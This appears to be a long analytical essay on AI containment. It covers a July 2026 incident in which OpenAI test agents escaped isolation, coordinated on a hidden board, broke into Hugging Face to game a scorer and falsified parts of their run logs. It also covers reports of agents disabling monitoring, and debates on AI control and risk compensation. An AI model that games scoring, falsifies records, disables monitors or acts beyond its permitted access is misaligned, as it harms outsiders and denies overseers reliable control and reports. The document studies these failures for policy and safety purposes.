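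Restricting a model to internal use protects the public from misuse better than releasing it does. A criminal cannot ask Model 2 for help with an attack if only Anthropic's staff can use it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause does not apply to internal use, so it does little to protect against a model that is itself misaligned. Two other measures in the announcement address that problem more directly: a delay in training the next model, and an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI.

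That second measure addresses a risk particular to internal use. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. A model kept from the public can therefore still affect it by helping to build later models. Anthropic's risk report considers whether a misaligned model might do its research slightly badly across many tasks, with no single failure bad enough to notice. A sandbox would not prevent this, because the model could do it without leaving the sandbox.

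For other risks, Anthropic uses two kinds of safeguard. Some, including sandboxes, automatic filters and code reviews, block an action before it takes effect. Others scan records of what the model has done. The second kind can limit damage that staff can reverse, such as a bad change to a program, but it is of little use after an irreversible action. The company also reviews a model before letting staff use it, so someone at least has to decide to deploy it internally.

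Outsiders have had little opportunity to check that decision. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect better terms in future. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, the model whose trustworthiness is in question.

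A public release lets thousands of outside users discover a model's faults but also exposes them to those faults. Internal use avoids that exposure, but it leaves the developer to find the problems and decide which ones to disclose. The damage can also still spread outside the company. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most alarming accidents, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company.

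## The OpenAI containment failure of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, and it ran them with reduced safeguards. Testers often do this because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything, but safety then depends mostly on containment. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got past both restrictions.

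The known damage was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The failure of oversight was more serious. According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the attack without help, and OpenAI took several more days to trace it to one of its own tests.

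### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited the evaluator METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack.

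Many of these agents had been given unintentionally impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, while Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get answers. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and they went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

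The agents resemble the invoice-paying model that aims to win its auditor's approval. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any solution they had reached in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check. A model that expects an audit normally has a reason to pay its invoices correctly, but an agent with an impossible task can't pass by doing honest work, so the expected check gave these agents a reason to interfere with the scorer.

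They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own runs. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified steps, all of them small. Developers that plan to judge a model by its logs therefore need to protect those logs from the model too.

The test was unusual because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and some of them could not succeed. METR's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work. But OpenAI had built the containment for this kind of test, so the unusual setting does not excuse the containment's failure.

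### What OpenAI stopped and how it restarted

OpenAI described its first response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Much of the response concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and engineers use its scores to adjust it. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the company stopped training its latest models again in late September after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports the restart on 23 October.

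| When | What OpenAI stopped | Terms for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the incident | Advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use internet-connected tools | Stricter isolation, with each workload considered separately |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
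| August, with no end date given | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller trials, tests of the safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Late September to 23 October | Training of its latest models | Tighter security and no internet access during training |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its AI development over safety, Fortune (2026) reports. The Hugging Face incident was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on dangerous abilities, already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even one it did not plan to deploy. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures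 were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had added urgency.

The two reasons make it hard to tell how much OpenAI would have changed because of the break-in alone. One clear advantage of the Astra rule was that OpenAI had written it before knowing which model would trigger it. OpenAI had no similar public rule for how much damage to an outsider would stop a test, so it had to work out its response to Hugging Face afterwards.

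Among the changes, OpenAI put stronger barriers around any program that runs code written by a model, and designed its network so that one breach would not by itself open a path to the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models above a certain level of ability. Before July it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every use of models with tools, so an evaluation such as the one in July could get less monitoring than the model's abilities warranted. OpenAI estimates that the new system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

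Under the August rules, OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. A real attack could therefore continue for about an hour after it is first detected. Agents could do a lot in that time, since in July they sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, but an hour's delay is still far better than learning about an attack days later from the victim.

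In November OpenAI addressed part of this delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the August limits still apply, this speeds up only the last step, since most of the hour is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Training now also stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which may help more because nobody has to decide first.

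### What a safety case contains

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case method to safety-critical industries.

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. For a hacking test with 20,000 agents, the main claim might be that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. This could rest on claims that the agents cannot escape, that monitoring will detect any escape, and that staff can stop an escaped agent before it does serious damage. Each claim needs its own evidence. Engineers could hire a skilled team to attack the barriers, stage escapes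 to test the monitoring, and time the staff's response.

The argument connecting the claims in a safety case needs as much attention as the evidence. Suppose one agent in 1,000 gets out, and the monitoring misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, one agent in 10,000 will escape unnoticed, which is still about two agents in a test of this size. The failures may not be independent, because an agent clever enough to get out may also be better at avoiding the monitoring. METR also found that the July agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so a safety case based on testing agents one at a time would have underestimated the risk.

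Even a complete safety case doesn't prove that nothing will go wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the new complexity that appears at each level of ability. Evidence from testing one model may not apply to the next, which may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, including getting past barriers that held it. An engineer who has tested an aircraft wing, by contrast, knows a lot about the next wing of the same design.

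In the meantime, OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and incident investigations. Several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for its safety case and any incidents, partly through their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if staff took too long to acknowledge a high-priority alert. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, so that they can undo the effects.

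The veto helps prevent one enthusiastic manager from pushing a run through, but all the reviewers IT之家 lists, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, work for the company, whose products may depend on the run going ahead. A safety case would be more convincing if an outside engineer could read it and object.

### Proof of safety or better containment

OpenAI resumed training after less than four weeks, with tighter security and no internet connection. Both measures limit what a model can do, whatever its goals are. If OpenAI had followed the strict form of the abstinence standard, which forbids even training until alignment is verified, its training would probably still be on hold.

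OpenAI's conditions cover alignment as well as containment. OpenAI said in August that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", and it wanted more evidence of alignment before it began its largest run. The company promised to do better than before but did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has met its condition or decided that it has waited long enough.

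OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. When it releases them, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. This order makes some sense because training changes a model continually, so an alignment test may be out of date within days. But it also means the sandboxes have to hold when the company knows least about the model.

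OpenAI's new terms are therefore a form of harm reduction, and their value depends on whether the barriers and monitoring work. The evidence so far is mixed. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in early October, after expanding its monitoring, OpenAI said agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and reporting this, but monitoring that a model can disable is weak support for a safety case.

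### What METR could investigate

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. When they complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. The three had far better access than METR's reviewers of Anthropic's risk report, who worked only from the report.

OpenAI also set the limits of METR's review. It chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The review did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation, or its plans for preventing another incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

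METR's investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. They acknowledge that this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Unlike the tobacco companies, OpenAI did not choose which research to pay for in this case, but investigators who need a company's invitation still have some reason to avoid offending it.

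METR's report explains the agents' actions much better than it explains OpenAI's failure to notice them. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### California's argument that the harm was foreseeable

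A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the agents' attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could hack and did not behave predictably, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. California argues that this conduct made the company a public nuisance, and that its safety assurances misled the public, in breach of the state's unfair competition law.

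OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint about being singled out is fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real companies' systems during tests. But it is a weak answer to the charge that the failure was foreseeable, because the more often other labs had seen similar failures, the easier it was for OpenAI to foresee this one.

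California's argument is weaker if it treats the reduced safeguards as wrong in themselves, because a developer that never tests what its model can do without safeguards will not know how dangerous it is if someone removes them. Its stronger point is that a company that removes one protection has to be more certain that the others work, and OpenAI apparently was not watching closely enough to know that they had failed.

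The lawsuit may also make more facts public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. OpenAI says it has cooperated, published a detailed technical report and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet tested these claims.

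The fines may matter less than the other remedies. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000, though another way of counting could produce a much larger sum. California is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from the alleged violations, which would be harder for the company to treat as a cost of doing business.

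### Harm before deployment

The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision to release the experimental models among them. A rule against deploying models without proof of alignment would not have prevented this. It might even have led to more such tests, because developers would need them to gather the proof. Only the stricter rule against training or running such models at all would have removed the risk, but it would also have removed a main source of evidence about them. Harm reduction would not prevent attacks during tests either if it covered only products, so its limits have to begin when a model becomes capable of doing damage.

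Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and gained nothing from it. As when prescribed tablets reach teenagers, the failure of containment harmed someone outside the programme. Hugging Face was at least a technology company that could spot an intrusion and stop it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. The owners of those targets may be less well prepared, and an accident that nobody notices cannot serve as a warning.

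Neither one failure nor one successful month under the new limits is enough to judge whether containment can work. The 80 losses of control are also hard to interpret on their own. They would be alarming in 400 tests and less so in 400,000, though a single severe escape could matter more than all the harmless ones. To judge whether the limits OpenAI adopted in the autumn have helped, a regulator would need the number of tests, the number of escapes and the damage each escape did, measured the same way before and after the change.

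## Does containing untrusted models make developers take more risk?

OpenAI resumed training in October 2026 after strengthening its containment. It might have stayed paused longer if it had not known how to do that. A developer that believes it can contain a misaligned model has less reason to avoid building one, so AI control could encourage the risks it is meant to reduce. Researchers were arguing about this well before the July incident, and much of the argument is about how companies would act if they had effective containment.

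### Preparing for companies that will not wait

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, described a company using perhaps 100,000 copies of a model, each working about 15 times as fast as a person, to do almost all of its research. The copies would need permission to change the company's code and run experiments on its models, which no sensible company would give to a stranger. Shlegeris expects companies to give it to unverified models anyway, because they will be in a hurry and unwilling to pay much for safety. He therefore wants cheap precautions that would work even if every copy had bad goals.

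Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that developers could control the first highly useful models without any fundamental breakthrough. Shlegeris says that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would deal with much of the problem, but that companies are not on track to adopt them. He does not expect such measures to contain models far more capable than people.

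Some developers accept his premise. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that competition, weak regulation and the benefits of powerful AI mean "we can't count on being able to wait" for a deep understanding of these systems. Anthropic would itself be deploying them, so the post partly describes the company's own intentions.

Syringe exchange rests on a similar prediction, but a company deciding whether to use a new model has much more choice than someone dependent on heroin. If the company would have waited without containment, then containment caused the deployment, and any resulting harm counts against containment.

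Shlegeris's own reasoning shows how this could happen. He says that a company might feel safer the day after catching its model trying to escape than it did the day before, because it would know one of the model's methods and could train its monitors to recognise it. The bad news might also be limited, since a company that already put the chance of misalignment at 30 per cent would learn only that the chance was about three times as high. He may be right that the barriers would be stronger, but his reasoning also gives the company a reason to keep using a model that it has caught working against it.

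### An extra safeguard or a permit

In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes two uses of containment. Developers can add it in case their models are less aligned than they think, or rely on it to use models they know are not aligned enough. Leike supports the first use, since monitoring is cheap and has almost no downside. He doubts that containment can justify using untrusted models, because developers don't know how well it works. They would have to test it against a model trying as hard as it could to get past it, and they can't be sure that they have drawn out the model's full ability or thought of every strategy.

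Suppose a developer believes its containment would stop nine out of ten misaligned models, when it would really stop only half. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, the true risk is 2.5 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent, a difference of 2 percentage points. If the developer uses the same containment to justify running a model that is 60 per cent likely to be misaligned, the true risk is 30 per cent rather than 6 per cent, a difference of 24 percentage points.

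Leike also wrote that control added little because models did not yet pose much misalignment risk. The July attack has made that judgement out of date. His doubt about measuring containment has held up better, and in its own risk report Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against a model with thoroughly bad goals.

The two uses are hard to separate in practice. A company may install a monitor only as an extra safeguard, but the monitor will still be there a year later when managers decide whether to use a model they trust less.

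### Accidents that containment would prevent

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that containment could remove useful warning shots. He thinks that if alignment is going badly, society would usually stop a misaligned AI even without containment, because taking over the world is hard and governments resist. The failed attempt would do some damage and frighten people into acting. Containment would prevent many of these medium-sized accidents but might not stop a much more capable model later. Kulveit compares containment to a dam that can hold ten-year floods but not fifty-year floods. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the bigger flood destroys more than it would have without the dam.

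He does not expect an attempt that containment stopped to have the same effect, because the company would have strong reason to announce only vaguely that its safety systems had worked. He points out that governments imposed rules on problems the aviation industry already knew about only after people had died.

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, takes the concern seriously but doubts that control does harm overall. He thinks looking for bad behaviour should produce more evidence of it. Kulveit's argument depends on accidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that would not be too dangerous themselves. Greenblatt thinks these are rare. A capable model with bad goals would do better to run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage research or manipulate people. Outsiders would see none of this, so without monitoring people might never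 find out. An escape could be more visible, but he expects a model that could cause obvious damage to wait until it had a plausible chance of success.

Kulveit replies that it matters who finds out. If a company's safety team learns that a model has sabotaged its work but the public doesn't, he doubts the company would shut down. He also expects models to make mistakes when they try to hide, which would make some of Greenblatt's invisible cases visible.

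Another reader objected on moral grounds that Kulveit would leave people unprotected because he expects them to draw the wrong lesson from being safe. Kulveit answered that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. The objection still applies to anyone who would withhold a working safeguard for this reason. Scott County's HIV outbreak helped change the law on syringe exchange, but that would not have justified keeping syringes from its residents.

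### What the reaction to July 2026 suggests

The attack on Hugging Face got past OpenAI's containment, so people could react to a real accident. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, compares the attack with earlier incidents that might have served as warnings but mostly did not.

| Incident | Effect outside the company | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers use Claude to automate attacks (reported November 2025) | Several successful intrusions | Front-page coverage and a congressional hearing |
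| An attacker uses Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican agencies (December 2025 to February 2026) | Theft of hundreds of millions of records | Very little |
| Claude Mythos Preview escapes from a sandbox (disclosed April 2026) | Posts on public web pages | Little notice of the escape |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | Access to five customer datasets | Letters from a House subcommittee and 15 states, then a lawsuit |

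The Mexican thefts were far larger, so the size of the harm does not explain the reaction. But a person directed those thefts, which makes them evidence of misuse rather than misalignment. The essay suggests that presentation also mattered, since OpenAI said publicly that its incident was important, while Anthropic described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document. If this is right, whether people treat a failure as a warning can depend on how the company reports it.

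Some of the evidence supports Kulveit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders handling a security incident in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. The evidence inside the company had not been enough to make OpenAI respond as it did after the attack became public, when it called the attack a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training.

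His prediction about vague announcements was partly right. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions at a press event days after the disclosure, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI published a full technical report about five weeks later. However, OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had revealed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. When containment stops an attempt, there is no outside victim to report it.

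Greenblatt can also point to the break-ins by Anthropic's own models, which harmed outsiders without alerting anyone. Anthropic found the break-ins only because it had kept logs and searched them after the July disclosure.

The US government also started worrying without an accident to prompt it. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that the Trump administration's hands-off approach began to change in April, after Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed national security officials. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told them that the July incident might not lead to regulation by itself but came soon after other events that had worried officials.

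This evidence suggests that public failures lead to more change than failures that only a company knows about. Companies could also publish the attempts that their containment stops, so the evidence does not show that containment should be weaker. It is unclear whether a warning shot would shift effort away from containment, as Kulveit might hope. OpenAI promised stricter alignment requirements but relied heavily on stronger containment.

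### The climber who is certain to fall

Kulveit fears that containment prevents small accidents. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), argue that safety work in general may be harmful because it postpones the first serious accident. They describe a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if someone gives it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

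Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work means that the first failure can be expected to come when AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a serious failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so the July attack does not count. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

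An optimist would reject the first and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers reply that safeguards always depend on fallible people and devices, and that preventing every disaster takes a precision that causing one doesn't require. Even if safety and danger grew at the same average rate, one bad period could lead to catastrophe.

If the damage from a failure doubles every year, containment that delays the first failure by one year is worthwhile only if the extra year gives developers a better than even chance of avoiding the failure altogether. If the delay is four years, the damage will be 16 times as great, and the chance has to be above about 94 per cent. The extra time is therefore valuable only if people use it well, for example to solve alignment.

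Other critics reject the second premise because some measures limit the damage when a failure occurs. The philosophers accept that this can work. Handles fixed to the rock will lead a climber to go higher, but she can also grab one as she falls. Some containment measures, such as the daily spending limit on the invoice-paying model, work the same way. A monitor that catches weak models but misses strong ones is more like chalk, which helps her climb higher but doesn't help once she falls.

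The best reply seems to be that of a reader in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, who objected that the paper overlooks the main measure some safety advocates want, which is to stop climbing. The climber is certain to fall only if she keeps going. Containment might give companies and governments time to agree on a pause, but it might also make a pause seem unnecessary.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Kulveit's hopes for small accidents. An early failure might be too mild to make anyone stop, while a worse one would end AI development for good. Cappelen and colleagues consider this view naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. The July attack was mild, and OpenAI was training its latest models again by late October.

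### Containment that works but solves the wrong problem

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that control addresses a small share of the danger. Control is mainly meant to stop early, roughly human-level AI from scheming, or hiding its goals and deliberately working against its overseers. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. When companies ask the early models how to align their successors, he expects the models to produce work that looks right but isn't. The companies cannot safely check that work by building a superintelligence to see what happens.

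This can go wrong even if the early model isn't scheming, because it may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators like, including clever arguments for their favourite ideas. A company could correctly conclude that the model wasn't scheming and still adopt a disastrous plan.

This objection matters more if the later risk, from superintelligence, is large. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that early AI causes a catastrophe and, if it does not, an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence does. The chance of survival is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. Perfect control of early AI raises it to 20 per cent, whereas cutting the later risk from 80 to 70 per cent raises it to 27 per cent. If the later risk is only 20 per cent, perfect control raises survival from 72 to 80 per cent, almost as much as halving the later risk would.

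Shlegeris agrees that these limits are real but does not think they justify giving control less than about a fifth of all safety research. He thinks preventing early models from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly useful. He also counts getting good research out of a scheming model as an aim of control, and if it worked, this would reduce the later risk too. About eight months later, Wentworth replied that they had identified their disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early models to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

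The July attack partly supports both Wentworth and Shlegeris. The agents were trying to get passing scores, which makes them more like the model Wentworth describes, which pleases its evaluators, than like one with a secret long-term plan. But better barriers would have stopped the agents whatever their motive, and Shlegeris had pointed out that control can also work against some models that are not scheming.

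Another reader asked Shlegeris whether companies would use these methods to build superintelligence just as much as to align it. He replied that this is an objection to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, but added, "Which isn't to say that it's wrong". He still thinks it is a good bet to help developers get more use out of AI for the same risk. The danger is that they will accept as much risk as before, or more, to get that extra use.

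### A developer that spends its extra safety

The economist Philip Trammell examines this danger with a mathematical model in *Notes on risk compensation*. Other people do an amount of safety work *S*. One developer then chooses a level of capability *C*, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

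*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*)

This equals 1 when *C* is zero and falls towards zero as *C* grows relative to *S*. For a given level of capability, more safety work always makes survival more likely.

The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there is not. The constant *k* is how much better the developer considers life without AI to be than a catastrophe. It chooses *C* to make its expected benefit as large as possible:

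*P* × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the benefit from surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*), and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding capability while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal. That happens when *C* + *k* equals *S*, so

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is no larger than *k*, even a little capability is not worth the risk, so the developer chooses zero. The table shows the results when *k* is 1, with and without a rule that *C* cannot exceed 1.

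| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen, no cap | Chance of survival, no cap | Capability chosen, cap of 1 | Chance of survival, cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.88 |

Without a cap, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 makes survival less likely. The extra safety work halves the risk that each unit of capability adds, so the developer keeps adding capability until *C* + *k* has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* is still 1, *C* triples, from 1 to 3. By the break-even rule for naloxone, doubling capability would already be enough to cancel the benefit of halving the risk per unit. The ratio *C*/*S* therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47.

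The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because it values the added capability more than the lost safety. A developer that thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe would have a *k* of zero. It would exactly double its capability, and the chance of survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did.

The cap reverses the result because it stops the developer from using greater safety to increase capability. When *S* is 4, the developer would like to choose *C* = 3, but the cap keeps it at 1. *C*/*S* therefore falls to 1/4 instead of rising to 3/4, and survival improves to 0.78.

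A cap could be a law or a natural limit on how much anyone can gain by being reckless. Trammell's example is airliners. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. But once planes were in wide use, most further safety work went into preventing crashes, because flying as carelessly as possible would save passengers only a little time and money. In the capped column of the table, survival likewise falls when the developer first finds AI worth using and rises after the developer reaches the limit.

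### When the model would apply to AI

Trammell says he does not know whether risk compensation is large or small for AI. His result depends on developers giving up a lot of capability for safety. One reader replied that developers were not doing this, and that if companies are already going as fast as they can, they can't respond to better safeguards by going faster. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected this to change.

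In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic kept a more capable model from the public. A company that is holding something back can release it when its safeguards improve, so risk compensation is a stronger concern now than when Trammell wrote. Competition may strengthen the concern further. Trammell points to stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race and drivers seem to offset much of any added safety by taking more risk.

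The model applies to all safety work, including alignment research, which could also lead a developer to take more risk. It therefore gives no reason to oppose containment in particular. Trammell advises favouring work that makes moderately capable systems safer but does less for the most capable ones, because it gives developers less reason to move to more capable systems. Containment fits this description fairly well if it works on early models and fails on much stronger ones, but the developer has to know at what level of capability it stops working.

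Overconfidence can do more damage than a developer's response to real safety improvements. Suppose *S* is 4 and *k* is 1, but the developer acts as if there had been twice as much safety work. It will choose a capability of 7 instead of 3, and the true chance of survival will be 0.17 instead of 0.47. Leike's doubt about testing containment therefore matters a great deal, because a developer that overestimates its barriers will take risks it would otherwise reject.

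Trammell also applies his reasoning to heroin, suggesting that if it were exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. The studies of naloxone and take-home methadone do not test this, because neither makes heroin nearly as safe as alcohol. They show, however, that smaller improvements in safety need not cause a large increase in use. AI developers might respond more strongly than drug users, since they can plan a release around a new safeguard and earn a lot from that release.

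### Evidence that could settle the question

Trammell knew of no estimates of risk compensation for AI. The events of 2026 provide examples but no measurements. In June, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Kahn and Forlini report that the government lifted the restrictions two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards and agreed to help develop a way to grade such weaknesses. OpenAI's restart in October followed a similar pattern.

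These cases show that better safeguards can lead to more use, but a sensible safety rule should also allow more use as safeguards improve. As with naloxone, researchers would have to weigh the added use against the fall in risk.

Suppose a developer's agents escape 10 times in every million tasks, and a new monitor cuts this to 4. The developer then raises its use from one million tasks a month to three million, and escapes rise from 10 a month to 12. If the developer would have doubled its use anyway, there would have been 20 escapes a month without the monitor, so the monitor prevented 8, even though a comparison of before and after suggests it backfired. AI use is growing so fast that such comparisons could be badly misleading.

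To tell whether a monitor led a developer to take more risk, researchers would need to know what the developer had planned before it knew about the monitor. Dated release plans and records of the permissions it gave its agents would help. Researchers could also compare companies that adopted the same safeguard at different times, as economists did with naloxone laws, although there are few leading developers and they watch one another closely. The records would have to include the severity of each escape, because a developer might respond to better monitoring by giving its agents riskier tasks rather than a larger number of tasks.

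A developer could run a small experiment by giving a stronger sandbox to a randomly chosen half of its engineering teams and counting how many extra permissions each half then gives its agents. If the teams with the stronger sandbox granted many more, that would be direct evidence of risk compensation among engineers. The experiment would not show how executives decide whether to train a more powerful AI, which is the response that matters most in Trammell's model. To study that, outsiders would need to see the company's forecasts and the minutes of its decisions, including any arguments that better containment made it safe to go ahead.

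## Proof before deployment or reporting afterwards: the rules proposed and passed by 2026

If better containment leads developers to take more risk, a government could forbid them to release a powerful model, or even to train one, until they had proved it safe. By the end of 2026, many prominent scientists had called for roughly this rule. Leading AI companies had proposed looser limits, and three American states had passed laws that mostly require developers to publish their plans and report accidents.

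### The case for waiting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that development could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it.

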